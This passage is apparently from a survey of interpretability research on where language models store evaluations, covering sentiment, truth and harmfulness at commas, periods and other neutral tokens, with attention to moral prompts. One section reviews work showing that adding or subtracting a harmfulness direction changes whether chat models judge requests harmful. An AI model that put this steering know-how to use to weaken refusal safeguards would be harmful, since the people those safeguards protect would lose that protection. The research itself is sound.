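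This is compatible with late evaluation, in which the words of a scenario mostly supply content for the model to evaluate later. But Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which neurons influence the model's judgment, because they changed nothing inside it. A neuron that responds to levers may well contribute to a judgment about pulling one. In the trolley prompts, the highest-ranked neuron with an ethical description typically ranked third, compared with ninth in the other prompts, but this difference is hard to interpret for the same reason.

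### The same heads for morals and manners

If a position matters in moral prompts, it's tempting to call it a place where the model makes moral judgments. Liga and colleagues give good reason to resist this. They selected ten attention heads in each model, using their earlier pairs, because copying the outputs of these heads changed the answer much more on moral prompts than on neutral ones. They then measured how much of the total effect the ten heads account for on the new pairs. If e(h) is the change in the score when only the output of head h comes from the better version, the share of that head is

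share(h) = |e(h)| / (|e(1)| + ... + |e(H)|)

where H is the number of heads in the model. The researchers added up the shares of the ten heads and divided the average for moral pairs by the average for normative pairs. A ratio of 1 means that the heads are equally important for both.

With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio over the 14 models was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads accounted for slightly less of the effect on moral pairs. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to matter. Even without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share of the effect was four to five times that of ten random heads, so they were not simply unimportant.

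To check whether the search had picked the wrong heads, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. They also chose heads on normative pairs and divided their share on normative pairs by their share on moral ones, which gave 1.01 and 1.12. Heads chosen for morality thus favoured their own category no more than heads chosen for the other norms did. The exception was a prompt without the two example sentences, where the original heads slightly favoured moral pairs, with a ratio of 1.12. Most of that difference remained when "socially" replaced "morally" (1.08).

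The heads also aren't used only for judging conduct. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but this difference came from whether the phrases were about people or things, not from whether they were normative. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share of the effect was the same on the raffle pairs as on the normative pairs.

Such conclusions depend heavily on the choice of comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the earlier moral pairs than on the neutral ones, which would make almost the whole model appear specialized for moral judgment. On average, the effect was 2.25 times as large. But the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words. When the researchers compared the same moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell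 to 1.03. A study that patched a comma or a period in moral prompts and in unrelated neutral prompts could go wrong in the same way.

The measure captures how much a head's output matters but not what it contains, so equal shares don't prove that the heads do the same thing in both cases. Without "morally" in the prompt, a classifier could use these heads' output to identify which of the five standards a pair involved with 83% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It was equally accurate with ten random heads, so this information is widespread, and finding it in these heads is little evidence of what they are for.

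The models make some use of that information. In the eight smallest models, the researchers identified a direction at the last position that corresponds to words such as "morality" and "ethics". Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight and affected the other pairs less or not at all. Most of the moral judgment therefore doesn't depend on this direction.

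Even components that pass a comparison with other norms may be responding to the subject matter. Liga and colleagues selected the 25 neurons in each layer whose response to the edit differed most between moral and normative pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling them at the last position reduced the gap by 9% on moral pairs and 1% on normative ones, measured on pairs not used in the selection. On the twins, disabling the same neurons reduced the gap by 5.9% for the moral members and 5.4% for the prudential ones. The neurons seem to respond to situations like an unfastened seatbelt, whoever is at risk. The gap shrank more for the moral members than for their twins only in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, by one to two percentage points.

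The depths at the edited tokens should also be interpreted cautiously, because they fall in the same range for moral and normative pairs. They show when information about an edit to conduct has reached later positions, and are not specific to morality. To call a position moral in a stronger sense, a researcher would have to show that patching it has a larger effect for moral pairs than for pairs of the same form about other norms, and that the difference persists when only the person at risk changes.

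## How sentiment is gathered at commas, periods and nouns

The idea that a model gathers an evaluation at neutral words comes from research on sentiment, where the model has to judge whether a film was good or how a person feels. Tigges and colleagues discovered this summarization motif in GPT-2 Small and then studied it in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how much a comma or period between the loaded words and the answer contributes to that answer, which Liga and colleagues' moral prompts can't show.

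### One direction for good and bad

Tigges and colleagues first needed a way to recognise sentiment in a hidden state. They wrote reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should complete with a word like "terrible". In the positive versions, the adjective and the verb are words like "incredible" and "enjoyed". The simplest estimate of a sentiment direction at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

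v = average h(positive adjectives) − average h(negative adjectives)

Four other methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way. None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

One of the methods, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that changes the answer most when patched. In Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model from the same family, patching this method's direction reversed the answer on every template review. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews with human ratings, the same direction reversed 53.5% of the answers. A random direction reversed 0.6%, and the directions from the four simpler methods reversed 12 to 17%. The large difference between methods calls for some caution because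 the search optimises for changed answers and, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, may get them by pushing hidden states outside their normal range.

The sentiment direction captures more than the tone of single words. When GPT-2 Small was given 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the sentiment at the negated word flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the method. This is possible because "never" comes before "fail", whereas causal masking would prevent a later correction from changing the sentiment at "fail".

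### Gathering at the second "movie"

Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small processes the template reviews, working backwards from its final prediction. They used path patching to find the attention heads that most directly affect the prediction, checked which words these heads attend to, and then looked for earlier heads that supply them with information. They found a circuit of nine heads. In the table below, 7.1 means head 1 in layer 7, with the model's 12 layers numbered 0 to 11.

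| What the heads do | Heads | Position they write to | Words they mainly read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the summary | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| Read the summary | 8.5, 9.10 | Last token | Second "movie" |
| Read the summary and the original words | 9.2 | Last token | Second "movie", adjective and verb |
| Read only the original words | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Last token | Adjective and verb |

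Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the sentiment of "horrible" and "hated" to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 carry it from there to the last token. Three of the six heads that write to the last token read only the original words, not the summary at "movie".

The circuit therefore combines gathering with direct reading, and gathering seems to be the smaller part. When Tigges and colleagues changed the output of head 7.1 only along the paths through heads 8.5 and 9.2, the logit difference shifted by 7%, and the same test on head 7.5 shifted it by 4%. When they patched whole hidden states, the second "movie" mattered at layers 8 and 9, which contain the heads that read it. Otherwise, the adjective and the verb were the most important positions before the end of the prompt.

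The template also has a comma right after the adjective and a period before "Conclusion", but the model doesn't appear to use either as a summary position. Between the adjective and the last token, attention head output matters only at the second "movie". Tigges and colleagues describe summarization as collecting information about an entity at one token, and the movie is the entity under review. A moral prompt that describes an act and continues "This is morally" has no repeated noun, but "This" could have the same function. An experiment that patches only punctuation might therefore miss the summary position.

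The researchers also tested what information the circuit uses. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb flipped the answer in 97% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction at the same positions flipped the answer in 58.3% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. A single good-or-bad direction thus accounted for roughly three quarters of the effect on the logit difference. In this simple task, the heads seem to pass on mainly whether the review is positive or negative, and to a lesser extent which adjective the reviewer chose.

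### The comma after "John hates parties"

The movie reviews require little memory because both loaded words suggest the same answer. Tigges and colleagues therefore wrote stories about two people with opposite preferences. One story might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" and continue with Mary, who loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a grand gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers compared the logits for "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model they found that could do the task.

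To answer correctly, the model has to use John's preference and ignore Mary's. The five heads with the largest direct effect on the answer mostly attend from the last token to the repeated "John" or to "feels". Most of the attention from those two words goes to the comma at the end of "John hates parties,". The information therefore passes through two sets of summary positions:

1. The comma collects John's attitude to parties.
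2. Attention heads copy it from the comma to the second "John" and to "feels".
3. Other heads, or the same heads acting at a later position, copy it from there to the last token.

Three of the five heads do both of the last two steps. Another, 17.19, also attends to the periods after the sentences about each person's preference. A sixth head, 12.17, copies information from the comma to "John" and "feels" but does not directly affect the answer. Tigges and colleagues did not fully work out how the information gets to the comma.

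To check that the model uses what is stored at the comma, the researchers also ran path patching on two of the heads that write to "John" and "feels". Changing the paths from the comma reduced performance more than changing those from the other words in the phrase. However, the researchers described these heads as relying "partially" on the comma in their preprint, and "primarily" in the version published in 2024 as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*.

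Because of causal masking, the hidden state at the comma can't contain any information about the gala, which comes two sentences later. It can contain only John's dislike of parties. To conclude that John is nervous, the model has to combine this attitude with the invitation at a later position, such as the second "John", "feels" or the last token. In these stories, the same circuit therefore gathers sentiment at the comma and evaluates the situation later. A moral prompt could work the same way if the sentence about the act ends before the prompt reveals something important, such as why the person did it.

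### Half from the phrase, half from the comma

Tigges and colleagues compared the comma with the words before it by replacing the value vectors at the comma, at those words, or at both with vectors from a story with the opposite preferences. They did this for both people in the story and froze the attention patterns.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
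| Words before the comma, with the comma unchanged | −38% |
| Commas alone | −37% |

By this measure, the comma matters as much as the phrase "John hates parties". The effects of replacing each one alone add up to the effect of replacing both, so the two seem to make separate contributions. If the comma were only a backup copy, replacing either one alone would do little damage, because the other would still provide the original information.

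Tigges and colleagues call the comma a partial bottleneck, and about half of the effect doesn't pass through it. Even replacing the whole phrase does not completely reverse the answer, possibly because the rest of the sentence still describes John as someone who "avoids" parties. The researchers sometimes used only the first 16 stories to save computation, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

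The −38% for the phrase comes from replacing "hates" and "parties" together, so it doesn't show how much the model reads directly from "hates". "Parties" comes after "hates", so its hidden state can already represent John's attitude to parties, and the model may gather information there as well. Separating the two words' effects would require replacing them one at a time. The experiment also doesn't show that punctuation is special, since Tigges and colleagues don't report the same test on other neutral words after the phrase, such as "and" or "them".

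Replacing the commas and replacing the phrases affected partly different attention heads, although one head responded strongly to both. This suggests that the model may have some heads that specialise in reading summaries of sentiment. If it read sentiment wherever it occurred, the same heads would probably respond in both cases.

### The effect of distance

In another version of the stories, the preference is its own sentence, ending in a period ("John loves parties."). Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text after it, such as a description of John's red hat and where he wears it. They divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the words before them. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally important.

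The last column in the table gives the period's share of the combined effect, calculated from each ratio r as r / (1 + r). This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive, as they were for the commas.

| Irrelevant tokens after the preference | Period-to-phrase ratio | Implied share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

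The period matters less than a third as much as the phrase when there is no irrelevant text, but 15% more than the phrase when there are 22 tokens of it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summarization may become more important as models handle longer texts, but they call these results only a first step.

The ratio alone doesn't show why this happens, because it can rise when the period becomes more important or when the phrase becomes less important. The added sentences have commas and periods, and the model may copy John's preference to those too.

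Distance can't be the only factor either. In the original stories, the comma was about as important as the phrase (37/38, or 0.97), although only five words separated it from the end of the sentence. For a period followed by ten irrelevant tokens, the ratio was only 0.63. The difference could come from the punctuation mark itself or from the text after it. The words "and avoids them whenever possible" continue to describe the same attitude, while the red hat is unrelated to it.

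If moral prompts behave similarly, a short prompt such as "She mocked a crying child. This is morally" is a poor test of whether the model gathers moral information at the period. A story that continues for several sentences after the act would be a better test, but the added sentences would have to be morally irrelevant. Otherwise, they could change the judgment as well as the distance between the act and the answer.

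### Commas in real movie reviews

A model might rely on a comma that always appears in the same place in stories built from a template. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank allows a harder test, because its commas appear wherever the reviewers put them. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and compared the probabilities that Pythia-2.8B gave to "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews with at least one comma that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

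They then removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states, either at every token or only at commas. In a separate test, they mean-ablated the commas, replacing each comma's entire hidden state with the average for commas in the dataset.

| Intervention | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 38 | 76% | 71% |
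| Remove it only at commas | 18 | 36% | 18% |
| Mean-ablate commas | 19 | 38% | 17% |

The third column explains the numbers in the preprint's abstract. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 100% has 50 points to lose before it does no better than chance. A loss of 38 points is 76% of that 50, and a loss of 18 points is 36%. The abstract describes the 36% as "nearly half" of the 76%, which is correct because commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, or 47%.

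The commas account for much less of the drop in logit difference, however. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduces the logit difference by 71%, while removing it only at commas reduces it by 18%, about a quarter as much. The two measures could differ because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, and removing the direction at commas may flip the reviews that the model only just got right while leaving most others with a comfortable margin. The commas' share of the sentiment signal is therefore smaller than their share of the lost accuracy, which is nearly half.

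As a control, Tigges and colleagues removed random directions at every token, which changed both measures by less than 1%. The damage therefore depends on which direction is removed. But they don't report removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of other neutral words. If removing it at words like "the" or "and" did as much damage, the model would be storing sentiment throughout the sentence and not especially at commas. The test covers only commas, so the evidence about periods comes entirely from the party stories.

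Mean-ablating the commas erases everything that distinguishes one comma from another, yet it does about the same damage as removing only the sentiment direction. Most of what the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. The result also makes it less likely that the search found a direction the model doesn't normally use, because mean-ablation doesn't depend on any direction.

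A comma in a movie review apparently stores something close to "good" or "bad". The party stories alone can't show this, because the researchers replaced the comma's whole value vector in those experiments.

It is less clear that a model could form a moral verdict at a comma. Words like "dull" and "delightful" already express an evaluation, which an attention head only has to copy. "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it" contains no such word, so the model must infer that the act is careless before a later position can store that evaluation. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that the sentiment direction could be split into more specific features. Disapproval of an act might be different from dislike of a film.

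Neutral words may do more than store copies. Tigges and colleagues found individual neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to "however" after something negative, or to "but" after "not bad". Because these neurons are in MLP blocks, attention heads must first have moved information about the earlier words to "but". The researchers present these examples as anecdotes and did not test whether the neurons matter for the circuits they had traced.

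### Later research on sentiment and emotion

GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and the largest Pythia model in these experiments is smaller than many models that researchers have since tested on moral prompts. Several newer studies of sentiment or emotion mostly compare layers or loaded words and don't repeat the tests on commas and periods.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, also used the smallest GPT-2 model and patched sentiment words and other words separately in 2,000 pairs of sentences. In the early layers, patching the sentiment words had a significantly larger effect. As with the moral prompts, this result would be expected under any of the three accounts. The comparison also averages all the other words together, including those before the edit, which could hide the effect of an important word after the edit.

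Hatua also tested 8,000 pairs involving negation, sarcasm and other kinds of context, and found that many of them had their largest effects in the last layers. He concludes that GPT-2 combines sentiment with context mainly in layers 8 to 11. That would be later than the changes Tigges and colleagues saw at words like "fail", some of which flipped sentiment after only a few layers. But Tigges and colleagues looked at the sentiment direction at the negated word, while Hatua measured sentiment with a probe on the final layer. A negation could change the hidden state at "fail" early and still affect that probe mostly through later layers.

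In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) studied newer Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One example has three versions, in which a person is accepted into a dream PhD program, rejected from it, or just emailed about it. Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good-news or bad-news version into the neutral one and recorded the layer where this had the largest effect. That layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" trigger a quick response, whereas good news requires more context.

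Venkatesh describes copying the hidden states at a layer without restricting the patch to particular positions. But copying all of them would reproduce the good-news or bad-news run exactly, whatever the layer, so no layer should stand out. If the patch covered only the last position, the early peak for bad news could be an artefact. Bad news lowers the score, so if the "maximum" effect means the highest value rather than the largest change in either direction, it would fall in an early layer, where the patch does almost nothing. Until someone repeats the experiment with the positions specified, the result is weak evidence that models process bad news earlier. The experiment also doesn't test whether sentiment is gathered at commas, periods and nouns.

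Of these studies, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing positions. It trained probes to identify emotions from the hidden states at the last token, and they worked best from around the middle layers onwards in all the models tested. When the test was repeated on the last five tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, the signal became steadily stronger towards the end. This fits a model that collects information at the answer position, but it would also fit one that first stored the information at a comma before those five tokens. Probe results also don't show which positions the model uses.

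Newer models may not use punctuation the way GPT-2 and Pythia do. On a different task, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that the role of periods differs between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models, so a replication on moral prompts would need to cover several model families.

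## Whether truth and harmfulness are also gathered at sentence ends

A model can recognize a negative film review from the single word "horrible", but to tell that "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, it has to combine the city with the country. Judging that an act is wrong similarly requires combining the act with its circumstances. Research on truth therefore tests whether a model stores a judgment at the end of a sentence when it has to compute that judgment from several parts of the sentence.

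### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, each labeled as such. The prompt then ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model should complete with "FALSE". A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much the log probability of "TRUE" rose relative to that of "FALSE".

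Three groups of hidden states had a large effect:

- those at the name of the city, which probably represent just "Chicago" or "Toronto";
- those at the last word of the statement and the period after it;
- those at the end of the prompt, which the model's output step already converts into words like "true".

Effects at the edited word and the answer position are inevitable, so the informative effects are those at "Canada" and the period. These tokens are the same in both versions, yet patching them changes the answer.

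Because of causal masking, "Canada" is the first position with access to both the city and the country. The model could judge the statement there and copy the result to the period, or judge it at the period. It could also store only the pairing of Toronto with Canada and check it later. Marks and Tegmark proposed that these hidden states represent the statement's truth, but patching them whole can't show this.

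They tested the idea with a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. The simplest sentiment direction was calculated in the same way. The hidden states came from the period in layer 15 of 40, and the statements stood alone, without examples or a question about truth. The researchers calculated the direction from statements about cities and their negations, then used it to change the model's judgment of translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." Adding the direction at the end of false statements closed 85% of the gap between the model's answers to false and true ones. Subtracting it from true statements moved the answers 97% of the way toward those for false ones. Information about which city is in which country is unlikely to affect judgments of Spanish vocabulary like this, so the hidden states seem to contain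 something that true statements on different topics share.

Some of what they share may be plausibility. Marks and Tegmark calculated another direction from non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. On the translations, it still closed 70% of the gap for false statements and 54% for true ones. True translations are much more probable as text than false ones, which helps explain this. But classifiers trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the model must represent more than plausibility.

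The experiment also shifted the last word and the period together, so the period's own contribution is unknown. Models also differ in how they use the end of a statement. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 used it for statements about both cities and translations, but the 70-billion-parameter version used it only for statements about cities.

The information stored at the period also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities points the opposite way for statements containing "not". The two directions align only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents how closely words such as "Beijing" and "China" are associated, and later something more like truth. In a moral scenario, the period could hold an association between mocking and cruelty in early layers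 and a judgment of the act in later ones, so researchers should test more than one layer.

### Why a model would judge a sentence early

The statements that stood alone came with no question about their truth. A judgment made before any question is surprising if, as Mamidanna and colleagues suspect, positions have little capacity left for computation that helps later ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false ones near false ones, knowing whether the last statement was true helps to predict the next. They trained a one-layer model on text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction.

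Moral text could provide a similar incentive, because cruelty in a story makes anger or punishment more likely in the sentences that follow. But Ravfogel and colleagues studied only factual statements.

Some evidence suggests that models use such a judgment when processing later sentences. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction to see whether the representation of the hypothesis after it would move too. Their results suggest that these directions help the model draw inferences from earlier sentences. However, context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the probes' output as well.

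The period itself may not matter. *The Geometry of Truth* used hidden states at the period partly for convenience, because those at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, grouping all statements that ended in "China". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts ending in a period with those ending in a colon and found very similar truth directions, especially in the later layers. The model may represent truth at whatever token comes after the statement.

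The end of a sentence is not always the best place to look for a truth signal. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that a model carries this signal unchanged to the last token. It recommends probing where the statement becomes true or false, and reports that probes trained on last tokens also give confident labels to words such as "the" and "city", before there is anything to judge. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that when models generate their own answers, the signal is strongest at the exact words of the answer and weaker at the end of the text. In a moral scenario, the corresponding place would be the word that completes the act, such as "child", which may come well before the period.

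### Harmfulness at the end of a request

Chat models have to judge whether a request is harmful before they respond. In their input, template tokens after the user's message mark where the message ends and the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token, which is the answer position. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request. When the researchers left out the template tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests.

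| Model | Refusals with template tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 98% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the decision to refuse forms partly on the template tokens. But the unfamiliar format alone could change the models' behavior, so the table is weak evidence about what these tokens store.

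A better test uses requests where harmfulness and refusal come apart. Llama 3 refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance, and the models also accepted some requests that were harmful. For each position, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared the hidden state h of each misjudged request with the two averages, using cosine similarity:

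s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, the misjudged requests mostly grouped by harmfulness, with harmless requests near other harmless ones even if the model had refused them. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model had refused them. Zhao and colleagues also examined two tokens before the end of the instruction and all the template tokens, but both types of misjudged request grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

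The researchers then calculated a direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and one for refusal at the last template token. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced 94% refusals at the best layer and the refusal direction 100%. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A model should answer "Certainly" if it considers the request harmful and "No" if it is merely inclined to refuse.

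Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them as "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No". Results were similar when the question was whether the instruction conflicts with ethical standards, which is close to asking for a moral judgment.

These experiments show what the harmfulness direction represents in the model, but they don't show that the model relies on the last token of the instruction, because Zhao and colleagues added the direction to all the tokens before the question. Testing that would require replacing only the last token's hidden state with one from a matching harmless request.

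That token isn't always punctuation, either. Among the requests printed in the paper, one ends in the word "do", another ends in a period, and the question about options ends in a question mark. If the harmful and harmless requests differ in how they end, some of the grouping could come from the type of token. But this wouldn't explain the effects of adding the direction.

The representation at the end of the instruction also contains some information about the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the average for its refusal direction was 0.89. When the researchers subtracted this category's own harmfulness direction from its requests, the model answered that they were not harmful in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning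 had this effect in only 32%. The model apparently doesn't reduce the request to a single value between harmless and harmful before the template tokens.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) provides less precise patching evidence about position. It divides prompts into quarters and replaces hidden states with ones from harmless runs. Tokens in the final quarter had by far the largest effect, and patching one of them was almost as effective as patching the whole quarter. But the final quarter includes the answer position, so the result provides little information about the end of the instruction.

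Harmfulness and truth are both imperfect analogies for moral judgment. A request to summarise a murder trial is harmless even though it describes a terrible act. Chat models are also trained when to refuse, which may lead them to assess harm just before they reply. The models that complete "is morally" in Liga and colleagues' study may have had no such training, and in a longer story the act can be several sentences away from the answer. The truth experiments avoided these problems by using models without chat training and putting the sentence end before the question. But judging an act requires a standard of conduct in addition to the knowledge about the world needed to judge a fact.

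### Which models need their punctuation

If models generally gather information at sentence ends, disrupting punctuation should damage their performance on many tasks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* tested this on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer true, false or unknown. They then set hidden states to zero in one layer at a time. Punctuation counted as necessary if zeroing its hidden states ruined the answers, and as sufficient if the model still answered well after they zeroed all the others.

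In another experiment, they replaced the hidden state at the first period with one from a different puzzle. For example, they replaced the hidden state at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. An answer of "true" suggests that the hidden state at the period contained the information from its sentence.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is also necessary | Effect of replacing the first period |
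|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 7 to 11 | All five | Largest at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek (24 layers) | First and last | First | About 60% of answers match the new sentence at layer 4, just over 20% at most other layers |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None | Negligible |

GPT-2's late layers are weaker evidence for punctuation than they appear, because most of the effect comes from the question mark, which alone is both necessary and sufficient in these layers. The question mark is also the last token of the example puzzle, so it is presumably the answer position, which should contain everything the model needs by then.

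Replacing the words of the first sentence changes GPT-2's answers in the early layers, but this effect has mostly disappeared by layer 4, where replacing the period has the most effect. In DeepSeek, the effect of replacing the words also drops sharply at the layer where replacing the period has the most effect. We would expect this pattern if the models gather information at the period, although in DeepSeek the information seems to be available there for only one layer. The researchers speculate that Gemma differs because it has a larger context window than GPT-2 or because its training involved distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. With only one model of each type, they couldn't test either explanation.

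In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from the hidden states at a single token. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text, and it did best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. This held across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. The results show that information about the context can be decoded at these tokens, but not that the models use it.

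The researchers also deleted punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that periods matter more over longer distances. But deleting common function words lowered accuracy more in almost every case, so punctuation isn't unique. Some of the differences may be noise, since Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower on BABILong when GPT-4o removed only the words and marks it considered dispensable (30.8%) than when the researchers removed all of them (32.2%).

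### Storage or attention sink

Deleting or zeroing punctuation can hurt a model's performance even if the punctuation stores nothing about the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Many heads direct this surplus attention to an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the prompt, but it can also be a punctuation mark.

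Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a period whose value vector is close to zero, and 0.1 to "child". If a researcher deletes the period, the weight on "child" rises to 1, and the head copies ten times as much from that word. The model's answer may change even though the period held no information about the story. Setting the period's hidden state to zero can cause similar damage because it changes the period's key.

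One result from the logic puzzles suggests that this kind of disruption does occur. GPT-2 performed well when only the question mark was kept in layer 4, so the question mark must already have held what the model needed. Yet zeroing only the periods in that layer ruined the answers, which the loss of information at the periods can't explain. Performance also got steadily worse as the researchers restored more of the other words, while keeping the question mark and leaving the periods at zero. They suggest that the other words "dilute" the question mark.

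A period may also matter because it marks where a sentence ends, which helps a model work out which words belong together. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes features of a small model, SmolLM2, that respond to periods and other sentence boundaries whatever the sentence is about. Another language model wrote these descriptions from examples, and nobody tested what the features do. Still, removing a period would remove such a boundary signal along with any information the model stores at the period.

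Swapping hidden states between matched punctuation tokens, instead of deleting the tokens, controls for both problems. If the periods after "She mocked a crying child" and "She comforted a crying child" serve only as sinks or boundary markers, the swap should leave the answer almost unchanged. If the answer moves towards the other sentence's answer, the period must carry information about the act. Mean-ablation, which Tigges and colleagues used on commas, partly controls for the same problems, because a comma with an averaged hidden state can still act as a sink or a boundary.

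By this standard, the truth experiments and the period swap in GPT-2 and DeepSeek are good evidence that models store information at the end of a statement, but the results of deleting punctuation from MMLU and BABILong are not. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* also found an effect from a swap on moral dilemmas. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, patching only newlines and indentation in the model's response recovered 11.4% of the difference between two prompts, clearly more than patching the same number of random tokens. So a recent Gemma model carries information at tokens without meaning, at least in its own responses. But the prompts differed only in whether the user said "I think the author is in the wrong", so the patch traced the influence of the user's opinion, not the model's judgment of the act.

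A successful swap wouldn't show that a period stores a judgment, because it might store only a fact, as the period after "Ben is purple" did. Marks and Tegmark went further, using a direction from one topic to change answers about another. A similar test for morality would calculate a direction from the periods after acts of theft and lying, then add it at the period after "She comforted a crying child". If the model then called the act wrong, that would show that a period can carry an evaluation that doesn't depend on what the person did.

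## What lies between the action and the answer in moral prompts

In the moral pairs that Liga and colleagues tested, patching the edited tokens restores at least half of the behavioural gap only in about the first quarter of the model's depth. Patching the answer position doesn't restore that much until a depth of 0.53, or 0.67 when the prompt includes the word "morally". In a 32-layer model, this means that from roughly layer 8 to layer 17, or to layer 21 with "morally", neither patch restores half of the gap. The model still has the information about the act in these layers, because its answer depends on it, but these two measurements don't show where that information is.

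The depths at which the two curves cross one half also don't show that most of it sits at the tokens in between. If the edited token and the answer position each recover 0.45 at depth 0.4, both fall short of half, yet the other tokens may hold very little. If each recovered 0.10 instead, the other tokens would probably hold most of it. The crossing depths can't distinguish these cases. Adding the full curves together, layer by layer, would give only a rough estimate of how much the tokens in between hold, because recoveries need not add up to 1.

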